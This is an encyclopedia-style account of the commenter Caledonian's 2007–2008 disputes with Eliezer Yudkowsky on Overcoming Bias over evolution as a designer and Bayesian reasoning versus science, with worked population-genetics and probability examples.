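# Caledonian's disputes with Eliezer Yudkowsky over evolution, Bayesian reasoning and science on Overcoming Bias, 2007–2008

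## Caledonian, Overcoming Bias and the posts in dispute

Caledonian was the pseudonym of a commenter on Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in human judgment. In 2007 and 2008, Caledonian repeatedly contradicted Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the blog's two main writers, in the comments under his posts. Yudkowsky wrote about reasoning, science, evolution and minds, and at his busiest published about a post a day. The two argued mostly about how good a designer natural selection is and whether probability theory is a better guide to belief than the ordinary practice of science. Yudkowsky's posts later became the founding texts of LessWrong, a forum that opened in 2009, where readers know the linked series as the Sequences. The comments moved with the posts, so many of the objections are still there.

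### The blog and its comment threads

Overcoming Bias opened in November 2006. Its first post seems to date from the 20th, according to the *Timeline of the rationality community*. On the 23rd, *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), a notice on another blog, described it as a public forum and part of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and named Robin Hanson, Nick Bostrom, Hal Finney, Peter McCluskey and Yudkowsky among the people behind it. An early snapshot of the site lists twenty-one contributors. Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of the posts, according to the blog's *About* page. Hanson was an economist at George Mason University. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, an artificial intelligence research group later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

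The blog was about how to bring beliefs closer to reality despite biases such as overconfidence and wishful thinking. Its founders also counted as a bias the belief that one has already corrected for the others. This made the blog an unusual place to argue, because either side could treat the other's confidence as a sign of bias.

Yudkowsky wrote on Overcoming Bias to teach the reasoning skills he thought AI safety research required. LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* traces this aim to a mailing list and chat channel he set up around 2001, where he grew frustrated with people who could not think in ways he considered obviously rational. He tried to teach them Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence, and failed. He then worked on AI safety directly, made less progress than he wanted, and returned to teaching. His posts were therefore lessons as much as opinions.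 Many of them build on earlier ones, so an objection to an early step could also affect posts much later in the series.

Comments appeared under each post in a single chronological list. Replies did not nest beneath the comment they answered, and readers could not vote. Anyone who wanted to answer a particular person had to name that person or quote the words at issue. In the thread under Yudkowsky's *An Alien God*, for example, a single comment replies to "Selfreferencing", then "Celeriac", then "Recovering", with a few lines for each. Several arguments could run through one thread at the same time, and a reply might appear far below the remark that prompted it. Because readers could not vote, there is no tally of which side they preferred in 2007, only the opinions that some of them wrote in comments.

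Overcoming Bias's published rules ask commenters to be polite, keep each comment under 500 words, and write no more than two of the ten most recent comments, or three on rare occasions. But the page with these rules also covers the blog's history up to 2013, so it is weak evidence of what anyone enforced in 2007.

In early 2009 Yudkowsky left for LessWrong, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog. The new forum began in February according to LessWrong, and in early March according to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. Its first material was Yudkowsky's old posts. The site ran on Reddit-style software, with nested replies and votes that add up to a score called karma. A comment from 2007 may therefore have a karma score today, but all the votes were cast after the move. A low score on one of Caledonian's comments reflects the judgment of LessWrong's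 readers, who came to the thread later and often as admirers of the post above it.

LessWrong readers also kept commenting on the old posts. One commenter on *The Wonder of Evolution*, posted on 2 November 2007, mentions the end of Operation Desert Storm as "twenty some years ago". The operation ended in 1991, so the commenter wrote this at least three or four years after the post went up. In 2011 some LessWrong members were rereading the old posts in order and discussing them in new threads; *[SEQ RERUN] The Wonder of Evolution*, the instalment of 15 October, directs readers to comment there and not under the original. A comment's appearance under an old post therefore doesn't prove that Caledonian could have read it, or that its writer ever argued with Caledonian.

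### Caledonian in the surviving threads

On LessWrong, the commenter appears as "Caledonian2". The number was most probably added when the comments were imported from Overcoming Bias, since a forum with user accounts can give each name to only one user, and a name already in use has to be changed. The threads contain no evidence of a second writer. Caledonian's identity remains unknown, and the arguments do not depend on it. Pseudonyms were common on the blog, and a similar name on another site is not evidence that it belongs to the same person.

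The disputes covered here concern posts from mid-2007 to mid-2008. Counting Caledonian's surviving comments would give only a minimum, and the earliest and latest of them may not be the first and last Caledonian wrote. The disputes repeatedly involve two subjects, evolution and the pairing of evidence and science. A third dispute developed alongside them over Caledonian's manner and what the blog should do about it.

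One surviving copy of the thread under *The Wonder of Evolution* omits commenters' names, which makes it hard to tell which comments are Caledonian's. Near the top, a commenter calls evolution "unspeakably powerful", says human designers cannot match it, and ends by jeering "How that must vex you!" about the universe's indifference. Two comments later, someone addresses Caledonian by name, grants that some of evolution's designs are impressive, and says the taunting is not useful and should stop. It is easy to infer from this reply that Caledonian wrote the jeer, but the reply is the only evidence in that copy, and only a copy with names can settle the question. Misattribution is more likely further down, where several people debate whether a human engineer or a blind process makes better machines, and more than one of them could have written a sentence in favour of evolution.

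At least one version of the same thread also has gaps. It includes the reply to Caledonian but not the comment being answered. Further down, someone rebuts the statement that a human-built computer is inferior to the one evolution produced, but that statement appears only as a quotation in the rebuttal. Readers of this version see one side of the exchange in full, but only the parts of the other side that an opponent chose to quote.

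Deletions are harder to detect than gaps between two copies, which show up when the copies are compared. A comment deleted from a flat list leaves no trace unless another writer had already quoted or answered it. This matters more for Caledonian than for most commenters, given the complaints about tone. The sharpest comments were the most likely to be deleted, so the surviving ones may make Caledonian look milder than people in the thread found. Some arguments may also be missing because they shared a comment with an insult. The copies reliably preserve the wording of the comments they contain, which is enough to test an argument but not to judge Caledonian's temperament.

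### Natural selection and the posts of November 2007

Yudkowsky published thirty posts in November 2007, about a dozen of them on evolution. *An Alien God* opened the series on 2 November. It starts from the apparent purpose in nature, which often looks cruel. Yudkowsky cites Darwin's revulsion at ichneumon wasps, whose sting keeps the prey alive while the larvae eat it. He writes that everyone now knows the answer is "evolution", but he worries about people who say the word and stop there.

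Natural selection happens when organisms differ from one another, their offspring inherit some of the differences, and some of those inherited differences affect how many offspring an organism leaves. Traits that lead to more offspring then become more common, without anyone having to choose them.

Suppose that carriers of a gene leave 3% more offspring than non-carriers (a fitness advantage of s = 0.03) and, for simplicity, that each offspring has a single parent and matches it. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers then grows by a factor of 1.03 every generation. If one organism in a hundred carries the gene at the start, the ratio goes from 1 to 99 to 99 to 1 in about 311 generations, because 1.03³¹¹ is roughly 9,800, or 99 × 99. The gene reaches fixation when every member of the population carries it. This calculation leaves out luck, which matters a great deal while a gene is new and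 few organisms have it.

This explains how one useful gene spreads. It does not yet explain an eye or a wing, where many parts seem useless without the others, and *The Wonder of Evolution* takes up that difficulty. Yudkowsky's answer goes step by step:

1. A simple gene A is slightly useful on its own, and it spreads until every member of the population has it.
2. Gene B helps only in the presence of A. Since A is now always present, selection favours B too.
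3. A changed version of A appears, called A*, which relies on B.
4. A further gene C comes to rely on both A* and B, and a new version of B comes to rely on C.

After enough rounds of this, removing any single part breaks the machine, even though no step required two changes at once.

His example from biology is DNA and the ribosome. DNA stores the instructions for proteins, and the ribosome uses them to build proteins. Each seems pointless without the other. RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, can do a bit of both jobs, though less well than DNA and the ribosome, because it carries information and also folds into shapes that drive chemical reactions. Yudkowsky thinks RNA is almost certainly the single A from which the pair descends.

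Yudkowsky leaves the origin of life out of his account of evolution. Selection works on things that already copy themselves, so it could not have produced the first of them, which he calls a pure accident that had to happen only once. One commenter thought this division too neat and wanted to count the chemical forerunners of the first replicator as part of evolution's story. Yudkowsky's argument requires only that the first replicator copied itself badly and that this was good enough, so it does not depend on a sharp boundary.

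Yudkowsky wrote the series to correct two mistakes that he thought reinforced each other. Creationists describe evolution as a whirlwind that assembles an airliner out of scrap, and defenders of science, eager to be on the right side, respond by praising evolution's power and wisdom. He held that science has an exact idea of what evolution can do and that praise beyond that is an error. He thought people should marvel that such a slow, blind process produces working designs at all. He also concluded that human designers should not imitate evolution. The next day's post was titled *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, and in the one after it he tried to estimate how fast selection works and how much complexity it can maintain. Caledonian disputed Yudkowsky's low opinion of evolution as a designer.

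### Bayes' theorem and the posts on science

The other body of disputed posts begins in the middle of 2007 with essays on what counts as evidence and as an explanation. It resumes in May 2008 with a run of posts that set science and Bayes' theorem against each other. The theorem underlies both groups, and its simplest form uses odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how probable a hypothesis is compared with its alternatives before seeing the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. The posterior odds are the odds one should assign to the hypothesis after seeing the evidence.

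If a flat battery is to blame in 20% of cases where a car will not start, the prior odds of a flat battery are 1 to 4. The driver tries the headlights and finds them dim. If dim headlights occur with 90% of flat batteries and 15% of other faults, the likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 15, or 6. The posterior odds are then 6 to 4, so the probability of a flat battery has risen from 20% to 60%. If the headlights had been bright, the likelihood ratio would have been 10 ÷ 85, and the probability would have fallen to just under 3%.

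Dim lights could count in favour of the flat battery only because bright lights would have counted against it. A hypothesis that fits dim and bright lights equally well has a likelihood ratio of 1 either way, so checking the headlights cannot support it. That was the main lesson of the 2007 posts, in which Yudkowsky criticised explanations that sound scientific but would have fitted any result. He had the same complaint about people who just say "evolution".

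In his posts of May 2008, Yudkowsky went further and argued that a person who reasons well can sometimes reach the right answer before science would allow it. By "science" he meant a set of social rules: propose a hypothesis, test it by experiment, and trust what others can repeat. He argued that these rules are designed to work even when individual scientists reason poorly. His test case was quantum mechanics, where rival accounts of what the equations mean predict the same results in every experiment anyone can now perform. Science in his sense cannot decide between these accounts, but he said that Bayes' theorem can.

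In the odds form, if two theories give the same probability to every observation, the likelihood ratio between them is always 1 and the posterior odds always equal the prior odds. That verdict therefore has to come from the prior. A comment under *An Alien God*, unsigned in one copy, describes the usual way to build in such a preference. The commenter, a self-described Bayesian, penalises hypotheses for complexity they do not share with their rivals. When the probabilities come out even, the commenter judges them to be even and plans accordingly, rather than suspending judgment. The theorem does not settle whether a complexity penalty is enough to justify preferring one theory when no experiment can check it.

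## Whether evolution is a poor designer

Yudkowsky's main example of bad design was the human eye. In *An Alien God* he points out that the light-sensitive cells sit at the back of the retina. The nerves come out of the front and pass back through the retina to reach the brain, which leaves a blind spot. Other animals evolved retinas the right way round. An engineer would turn ours around, but no single mutation can do that. Turning the cells without rerouting the nerves would blind the animal, which would then leave few offspring, however good the finished eye would have been.

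Yudkowsky made the same complaint about taste. Calories were scarce for most of human history, so genes for craving them spread. An engineer would have tied flavour to what the body lacked, so that lettuce tasted delicious to anyone who was overweight or short of vitamins. He called some of evolution's work "incredibly poor design by human standards" and said he liked having a creator he could outwit. A later commenter credited Caledonian with replying that a mindless process was smarter than Yudkowsky, but the main argument began under the next post.

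### Eyes, brains and microchips

In *The Wonder of Evolution*, Yudkowsky argues that the first designer in the universe had to be a bad one. If an intelligent agent had designed nature, we would have to explain where that agent came from, and so on without end. Natural selection ends the regress because it is crude enough to start by accident. He therefore finds it marvelous that evolution works at all.

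Caledonian agreed that evolution is mindless and relies on trial and error, but thought it far better at design than people are. "You can't make designs better than it can", Caledonian wrote, adding that people can't even make designs as good. In Caledonian's view, people can at most patch what evolution has made, using brains that evolution also made. Caledonian very probably wrote the follow-ups, which are unsigned in one copy, because they respond to points someone had just put to Caledonian.

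The commenter who granted that some of evolution's designs are impressive also noted that they took billions of years, and argued that people should get a billion years too before anyone compares the results. Caledonian accepted that nobody could guess what humans might design in that time, but pointed to a much faster version of the process, the genetic algorithms that engineers had used to design microchips. Such a program scores a set of candidate designs, keeps the best, changes them at random and repeats. Caledonian asked what human designer came close to the results, but named no particular chip that could be compared with an engineer's work.

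Caledonian's other example was the brain, "the most sophisticated information-processing device in the known universe". Evolution had designed it, and Caledonian held that it also works on evolutionary principles. Both examples rested on a general argument that rational analysis can never match evolution, because human models of the world are only approximations, whereas evolution is part of the world itself. Caledonian compared evolution to flowing water, which cannot survey the land ahead but always responds correctly to the ground beneath it.

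An opponent answered that people had built Caledonian's computer, even if evolutionary algorithms had designed small parts that humans are unusually bad at designing. The opponent added that humans are part of reality too, and that a flawed model is better than none because a process without a model "can't plan for the future".

This last reply is the strongest in the thread. A process with no model can eliminate a bad design only after building it, while an engineer with a rough model can reject most bad designs on paper. Caledonian's comparison of selection to water flowing downhill, which Yudkowsky had also used, illustrates the difficulty. Water stops in the nearest hollow even if a much deeper valley lies beyond the next ridge. The backward retina is a hollow of this kind because every small change from it makes the eye worse.

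Caledonian conceded that evolution cannot plan, but replied that it "never fails to react appropriately to the local conditions", which humans do badly. Caledonian added that humans also plan poorly, citing the mass extinction they are now causing. This is a fair point about human foresight, but even a poor planner can redesign a retina on paper.

Caledonian then called the electronic computer inferior to the brain in virtually every way, except that it is easy to back up and people have spent fewer years writing viruses for it. A commenter replied with a list of advantages from LOGI, an earlier paper by Yudkowsky. Programs do repetitive work without getting bored or losing their place through distraction. Their hardware runs long chains of simple steps far faster than neurons, which fire about 200 times a second. People can also reconfigure them completely. The same reply said that cameras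 had surpassed the eye in just about every way. Some work in much dimmer light, point straight at the sun without damage, or detect radio waves and gamma rays. Some measure the wavelength of each incoming photon, while human colour vision relies on only three kinds of signal.

No single camera does all of this, and no camera grows from one cell or heals after a scratch. The examples still refute Caledonian's claim that people cannot match evolution's designs at all. In 2007 the brain was a better example for Caledonian than the eye, since no machine had nearly its range of abilities. It is a weaker example now, because computers do much of the reasoning and writing that only brains could do then.

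Caledonian could still say that evolution deserves the credit for cameras and computers, because it produced the people who built them. Another commenter made this argument, calling human design a clever shortcut found by the original evolutionary algorithm. Someone joked in reply that by the same logic the Big Bang built evolution. The objection is fair, because if every human achievement counts as evolution's, no human design could ever beat evolution's.

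Caledonian also compared evolution to Bayes' theorem, calling the theorem "smarter than the humans that use it". A rule with no understanding can beat unaided judgment, but someone has to choose the hypotheses and supply the probabilities before the theorem gives an answer. That makes it a poor model for evolution, which runs without a user.

### How slowly a useful gene spreads

On 3 November, in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, Yudkowsky put numbers on the slowness. He gave two formulas, where N is the size of the population and s the fitness advantage of the gene:

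generations to fixation = 2 ln(N) / s

chance of fixation = 2s

The formula for how many generations a new mutation takes to spread extends the simple calculation in which the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1 + s each generation. The ratio starts at about 1 to N, because a new mutation has one carrier, and reaches about N to 1 when the mutation has almost taken over, so it must grow by a factor of N². The natural logarithm of N² is 2 ln(N), and each generation adds roughly s to the logarithm of the ratio, so the spread takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations.

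In a population of 100,000, a gene with a 3% advantage needs about 768 generations (2 × 11.51 ÷ 0.03) to spread to everyone. It takes about 230 of those to go from one carrier to 1% of the population, and about as many to go from 99% to everyone. A population a hundred times larger would need only about 40% more generations.

The second formula accounts for chance. A gene with a single carrier may vanish because that carrier leaves no offspring. Suppose the number of copies passed on varies at random around an average of 1 + s, here 1.03, following the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent chance events. In 36% of cases the first carrier passes on no copy. Let p be the chance that the gene's line never dies out. The line dies out only if the line of every copy does, which for this distribution gives 1 − p = e^(−(1+s)p). When s is small, p is close to 2s.

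A 3% advantage thus gives a new gene about a 6% chance of taking over. Chance eliminates it the other 94% of the time, so on average the same useful mutation has to appear about seventeen times before it succeeds. This contradicts Caledonian's claim that evolution never fails to respond to local conditions. Even a gene that succeeds can take 768 generations to spread. At 25 years per human generation, that is about 19,000 years, which is longer than people have farmed, so tastes that suited hunter-gatherers could easily outlast the conditions that favoured them.

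Both formulas count generations, though, and a generation can be very short. Bacteria that divide every half hour go through 768 generations in sixteen days, and a genetic algorithm may run that many in minutes. Much of the complaint about slowness therefore doesn't apply to Caledonian's microchips, but the complaint about waste still does, because a blind search has to test a great many bad changes to find a good one.

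### When blind trials are worth their cost

In one of two comments under the 3 November post, Caledonian argued that random trial can be worthwhile despite its waste when engineers struggle for gains of 1% and the system is beyond human understanding. This is a much more modest claim than saying that people cannot match evolution's designs, and simple arithmetic shows when it is right.

In an invented example, a manufacturer wants a more efficient pump, but nobody understands the flow inside it well enough to predict the effect of changing its shape. An engineer costs $4,000 a week and finds a change that saves 1% of the energy in half of all weeks, so each gain costs $8,000 on average. A computer can test a random change for 10 cents, and one change in 5,000 gives the same saving. Blind search therefore costs about $500 per gain, a sixteenth as much as the engineer, even though almost every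 change it tries fails.

If nobody trusts the simulation, every change needs a $200 metal prototype, and a 1% gain from blind search costs $1 million. Blind search is also expensive with the cheap simulation if the next gain needs two particular changes at once and neither helps alone, which is the kind of problem Yudkowsky's retina poses. If each change turns up once in 5,000 tries, the pair turns up once in 25 million, and finding it costs $2.5 million. An engineer who can see how the two changes fit together may still need only a few weeks.

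Caledonian's argument holds where trials take few resources, a test reliably picks out the better design, and improvements come one step at a time. It also depends on the engineers knowing little about the pump, because the more they understand it, the fewer bad changes they have to try.

Other commenters on *The Wonder of Evolution* argued about randomness in general. One reported that a random walk often fits complicated data better than refined methods do. Another scoffed that only people in AI would build algorithms "stupider than a bag of bricks" and then praise "the healing power of noise". A third explained why noise can help in training a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting many numerical weights to reduce its errors. Training follows only the local slope, so it can settle in a shallow dip, and a random nudge may knock it out. But noise helps there because the slope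 already gives the training a direction, which a blind search lacks.

In the comments on *An Alien God*, Recovering irrationalist argued that feedback and checks and balances often survive where other designs fail, because nobody can foresee every problem. An unsigned reply, almost certainly by Yudkowsky because it promises separate posts on the subject, answered that "a random key does not fit a random lock". This is true of a single key, but someone who can try thousands with little effort, and can tell at once when the lock turns, may do well without knowing anything about locks.

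Later engineers kept the selection but replaced the blind changes. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, maintains a pool of computer programs. A language model reads some of them along with their scores and proposes edits. An automatic test runs and scores the new programs, and the better ones are added to the pool. One result was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work.

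Caledonian was right that repeated variation and selection can find things that human designers had missed. But AlphaEvolve's variations come from a language model that has learned from a great deal of human code, so they are far more likely to work than random edits, and the model can change several parts of a program at once. Caledonian had argued that evolution's strength lay in needing no model of the world, while the opponent called the lack of a model its weakness. AlphaEvolve depends on having a model, which supports the opponent's view.

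### Whether slowness needs a goal

Caledonian's other comment under the 3 November post was about how long complex animals took to evolve. Most of the main animal groups first appear in the fossil record during the Cambrian explosion, which began about 540 million years ago, after more than three billion years of selection. Caledonian replied that the delay counts against evolution only if complex animals were its telos, or goal. Doug_S., another commenter, had already made a similar point.

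This correctly answers the Cambrian example. The microbes of those three billion years were living and reproducing as microbes, and selection was adapting them to that life, so they were not failed attempts at animals. Yudkowsky could hardly disagree, since he insists in *An Alien God* that nothing in nature decides which genes ought to spread. He illustrates this with old elephants, which starve once their last set of teeth falls out. A painless death would not make their genes spread any less, but no process exists that would provide one.

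However, the formulas for fixation depend only on numbers of offspring, not on any such goal, so the telos objection does not change the figure of 768 generations.

Evolution can also be compared with engineers by picking a design and asking how long each would take to reach it. Yudkowsky made such a comparison on 3 November and repeated it the next day in *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. There he quotes the biologist Cynthia Kenyon, who said that a graduate student can do in an hour what evolution could not do in a billion years. He adds that, as far as biologists know, evolution has produced a freely rotating wheel only three times. The comparison depends heavily on which design is chosen. Engineers can easily make wheels, but they have not made a body that grows from a single cell and repairs itself, which selection has produced many times.

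The objection also creates a problem for Caledonian. If evolution has no aim, nobody can fault it for missing one, but calling its designs better than human ones still requires a standard. If that standard is leaving offspring, it can't be used to compare them with cameras and computers, which don't reproduce.

### The calculation that failed

In his post of 4 November, Yudkowsky asked whether billions of years of selection must achieve more than human intelligence can. He answered "Not necessarily" and tried to prove it by calculating how much useful information selection can keep in a genome.

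Yudkowsky measured selection in bits, where one bit is the power to eliminate half of the possibilities. If two parents have sixteen children and only two survive to breed, selection has cut the possibilities to an eighth, which is three bits. For mammals he estimated about one bit per generation. Mammals miscopy about one DNA base, or letter, in every hundred million per generation, and he reasoned that removing each harmful error takes, on average, one death. This holds even for a weakly harmful mutation, which spreads further before it kills anyone. With one bit of selection available per generation, he concluded that a genome could maintain no more than about a hundred million meaningful bases, or 25 megabytes at two bits per base. That is a small part of the three billion bases that humans carry.

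Yudkowsky then wrote a simulation to check his calculation, and its results contradicted it. In his program each pair of parents had four children, and the better half of the population survived to breed. The programmer Wei Dai rewrote the program and found that the amount of information selection could maintain rose with the inverse square of the error rate. Cutting errors tenfold would let a genome hold a hundred times as much information, not ten times as much, as Yudkowsky's reasoning implied. If that held generally, the entire human genome could be meaningful. Yudkowsky added a warning to the post and asked readers not to cite his calculation until he understood what had gone wrong.

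A commenter pointed to a likely reason, citing an abstract by the physicist David MacKay. It puts the gain at up to about one bit per generation when mutation is the only source of variation. When parents also mix their genes, the gain can grow with the square root of the genome's size, which is ten thousand for a genome of a hundred million bits. Sex combines good mutations from different parents in one child and bad ones in another, so a single death can remove several bad mutations.

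Another objection in the thread, unsigned in one copy, was that Yudkowsky had undercounted the deaths. Faulty sperm seldom reach the egg and many embryos die early, so much of the selection happens before anyone counts the children. The reply was that the measured error rate also excludes errors removed this early, so counting the extra deaths would mean counting the extra errors too, and the limit would not change.

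Yudkowsky insisted that science knows exactly what evolution can do, but his own attempt at an exact figure seems to have underestimated selection, possibly by a very wide margin. He maintained that only his mathematics had failed and that the older arguments in biology still stood. The failure weakens his case that evolution's total output must be modest, but it does little to support Caledonian's claim about design, because a genome that can hold more information can still build a retina backwards.

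## Bayesian reasoning, science and explanation

Caledonian answered the May 2008 posts on science and Bayes' theorem in four comments under Yudkowsky's *No Safe Defense, Not Even Science* (2008), published on 18 May. Caledonian defended the scientific method and blamed Yudkowsky for his own disappointment with it.

### What Yudkowsky held against science

Yudkowsky's complaint began with a theory he held at about eighteen, which predicted that microtubules, tiny tubes inside neurons, would support coherent quantum states. He later called the theory stupid. It bothered him that he had followed the rules he knew, because his theory made a new prediction that an experiment could refute. Under those rules he could have spent ten years testing it, got a negative result and been congratulated for admitting his error. The rules required a test but did not restrict where a theory came from.

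Around the time Yudkowsky saw the mistake, he was reading the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who studied errors of judgment, and the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who treated probability theory as an extension of logic. In *Science Isn't Strict Enough*, he describes what he learned from them as a stricter discipline that could have shown him in advance that he had "picked the wrong hypothesis to test."

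Bayes' theorem can give such a warning because it needs a prior probability. Suppose the microtubule theory started with a probability of 1 in 10,000. A result 100 times more likely if the theory were true than if it were false would raise that probability to only about 1%. Someone who works this out beforehand may decide to spend the ten years on something else.

*[SEQ RERUN] Science Doesn’t Trust Your Rationality* summarizes Yudkowsky's 14 May post as saying that scientists must gather overwhelming experimental evidence rather than trust anyone's calculation. Yudkowsky wrote that perfect Bayesians would need no social process of science. He also conceded that Bayesian reasoning is much harder to use, since a single error in a hundred steps can lead to any conclusion. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, all hundred are right only 37% of the time.

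A commenter called Gray Area asked Yudkowsky why he cared about untestable questions. Yudkowsky answered that scientists rarely go wrong for long on questions they can easily test, and that some questions nobody can yet test have very important consequences.

### Whether science had misled him

Caledonian replied, "Eliezer didn't trust science too much. He didn't trust it enough". Caledonian argued that the scientific method demands scepticism, open-mindedness and radical doubt, and that Yudkowsky had instead treated it as a faith, so the method itself needed no repair.

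Several commenters in the thread agreed with at least part of this. Brian_Jaress recalled that his high school lesson on the scientific method ended with an instruction to return to the beginning and repeat, which strongly implied that someone could do science properly and still get a wrong answer. He thought that if Yudkowsky had heard this but not "emotionally" believed it, Yudkowsky's teachers had not led him astray. bambi said that Yudkowsky's "Science" resembled the outline people give to small children, and that real scientists are forgiven for negative results but rarely rewarded for them.

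Peter Turney, who had a doctorate in the philosophy of science, recognised the view being criticised as roughly Karl Popper's, that scientists can refute theories but never prove them. Later philosophers had criticised and revised it heavily. Turney pointed out that a refutation needs an observation, which is itself a small theory that may be wrong. Commenters on neighbouring posts added that researchers learn as apprentices, mostly from examples, which conjectures are worth pursuing in their field, and that someone who took hypotheses from a Ouija board would have trouble getting funding.

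So working scientists do reject hypotheses before testing them, and Yudkowsky's account of science left much of this out. But his point about the written rules still holds. An apprentice in one field learns what is plausible there, which may not carry over to another field, and an eighteen-year-old working alone has no apprenticeship. Prior probabilities at least give an order for testing theories, but Caledonian's radical doubt would not have helped him choose either, because someone who doubts every untested theory equally has no reason to test one before another.

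An anonymous commenter asked Caledonian why most scientists ignored the insight if it was so old and trivial. William Tanksley answered that they were just busy thinking about something else. Yudkowsky had advised trusting no rule, which applies to that advice too. Tanksley liked the rule Turney had proposed instead: "Doubt everything, but one at a time, not all at once."

### Warnings about warnings

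Caledonian had little sympathy for a man who complained that nobody had warned him against taking "do not take things on faith" on faith. Caledonian argued that a teacher could add that warning, but students might misapply it too, and the teacher would then need to add another. "You cannot force people to apply a method consistently, rigorously, or intelligently", Caledonian wrote. This is the best of Caledonian's arguments about science, and it applies equally to Bayesian reasoning.

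Vladimir Nesov replied that the regress disappears once people use probabilities. An infinite series of doubts can have a finite total if the doubts shrink fast enough. For instance, a person might put the chance of an error in a conclusion at 10%, add 1% for an error in that estimate, then 0.1% for an error in the second estimate, and so on. The total never exceeds about 11.1%, so the person can act without being certain of anything.

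Caledonian answered only that the two of them were talking at cross purposes. Nesov complained, with some justification, that disagreeing without explaining did not help. But Caledonian was right, and the text Nesov had linked to in support of his own argument, Lewis Carroll's dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise, shows why. The tortoise accepts two premises but will not draw the conclusion until Achilles writes down a third, that the first two imply it. The tortoise accepts this as well, then asks for another premise saying that all three imply the conclusion. However many premises Achilles adds, they do not make the tortoise draw the conclusion.

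Caledonian was writing about people who know a rule and fail to follow it. Someone who had studied Bayes' theorem, for example, could accept prior odds of 1 to 4 and a likelihood ratio of 6, and still refuse to multiply them. Nesov had instead explained how someone who already reasons well can live with doubts about doubts.

Roland, another commenter, raised a different problem for Nesov: where the priors come from. He said nobody can start from nothing, and he took the tortoise to be hinting at assumptions people use without noticing. A similar dispute had started in January 2008, after Yudkowsky argued that nobody should give any claim a probability of exactly 0 or 1. A commenter called Janos thought it pointless to mark part of one's map of the world "maybe this map doesn't make any sense at all" while continuing to use the map for everything. Someone else answered that if probability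 theory fails, every choice is equally hopeless, so the possibility cancels out of any decision.

However, Caledonian went too far in saying that no addition to a lesson will make people apply it properly. A warning that reduces the share of students who make some mistake from 40% to 30% is worth giving, even though it doesn't work on everyone. Caledonian offered no evidence that warnings do less than this.

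Yudkowsky told readers in a postscript that his essay contained a flaw, and linked to an account of a teacher who hid an error in each lecture. Caledonian called the idea of adding flaws silly, since any work almost certainly has some already and authors cannot reliably judge their own work. That is probably true of most essays, but the exercise was meant to get readers to reread the essay, which a general reminder that authors make mistakes seldom does. Roland looked for the flaw, found nothing, and later came back with a suggestion.

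### Evidence and the choice of hypotheses

An example Yudkowsky gave in August 2007 shows that a correct rule can be hard to apply. In 1942 Earl Warren, later Chief Justice of the United States, argued that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". He took it to mean that a fifth column, a hidden group of saboteurs, was waiting for its moment. Yudkowsky objected that if sabotage would be evidence of a fifth column, its absence must be evidence against one.

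A commenter then divided the fifth column into organised and unorganised kinds. Suppose that an organised fifth column, an unorganised one and none at all each start with a probability of one third. Organised saboteurs would wait and strike together, while unorganised ones would almost certainly commit small acts of sabotage straight away. If nobody sees any small acts, an unorganised fifth column is nearly ruled out, and the other two possibilities rise to about one half each.

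The probability of a fifth column of either kind has fallen from two thirds to one half, as Yudkowsky's rule requires. But the probability of an organised one has risen from one third to one half, and Warren had said he feared an attack timed like Pearl Harbor. The numbers are invented and don't justify the internment that followed. They do show that two people can both follow Bayes' theorem and draw opposite conclusions from the same absence of sabotage, because they started with different lists of hypotheses.

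This fits a view that Caledonian expressed at least twice, that the method deserves more trust than its users. In the evolution thread of November 2007, Caledonian called Bayes' theorem smarter than the people who use it, and in May 2008 wrote that our judgment "is not adequate" to tell whether our own work contains flaws. Yudkowsky shared much of this distrust of human judgment, as his remark about a single error in a hundred steps shows, but he still thought individuals should sometimes back their own calculation against the scientific consensus.

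### Odds of 1,024 to 1

Yudkowsky's test case, in *The Dilemma*, was the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. The equations describe a measured particle as a combination of several possible results, yet an observer sees only one. On the traditional account, measurement makes the combination collapse to a single result. On the many-worlds account, there is no collapse, and every result happens in its own branch of the world, where an observer sees it. He thought many-worlds was clearly better because it doesn't need the extra law of collapse.

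In a simplified example, two theories assign the same probability to every observation, but one takes 10 more bits to write down. A simplicity prior halves a theory's probability for each extra bit, so the odds for the shorter theory start at 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. Because the likelihood ratio is 1, the data don't change these odds, and the shorter theory's probability of about 99.9% comes entirely from the prior.

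In *[SEQ RERUN] The Dilemma*, a later discussion of the post, one reader described the scientist's attitude as "don't care, same math, same predictions" and Yudkowsky's as a preference for the simpler model. Another reader saw little conflict in practice because they considered the scientific method a special case of Bayesian reasoning.

A defender of ordinary science can accept the arithmetic and ask where the 10 bits came from. A theory's length depends on the language it is written in. In a language with a short word for the extra law, the theory that was 10 bits longer might be 3 bits shorter, and the odds would then be 8 to 1 in its favour. When theories predict different things, the choice of language matters less as data accumulate, because a theory's length differs between any two general-purpose programming languages by at most a fixed number of bits, which enough data will outweigh.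 But no data can outweigh that difference when the theories predict the same things, so the choice of language matters most in the kind of case Yudkowsky picked.

It is also unclear what to count. Yudkowsky counted laws and not worlds, which is reasonable, since nobody penalises an astronomical theory for the number of stars it predicts. But a program that has to reproduce what one observer sees also needs bits to specify which branch that observer is in.

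Suppose the person who counted the 10 bits thinks there is a 5% chance that they made a mistake, and that the theories are equally likely if they did. The probability of the shorter theory then falls from 99.9% to about 97.4%, and the odds fall from 1,024:1 to about 38:1. The shorter theory is still a good bet, but a less certain one. A reader in *[SEQ RERUN] Science Doesn't Trust Your Rationality* asked how anyone could be sure that such a calculation was not just a new kind of "armchair reasoning", and nothing in the calculation itself can guarantee that.

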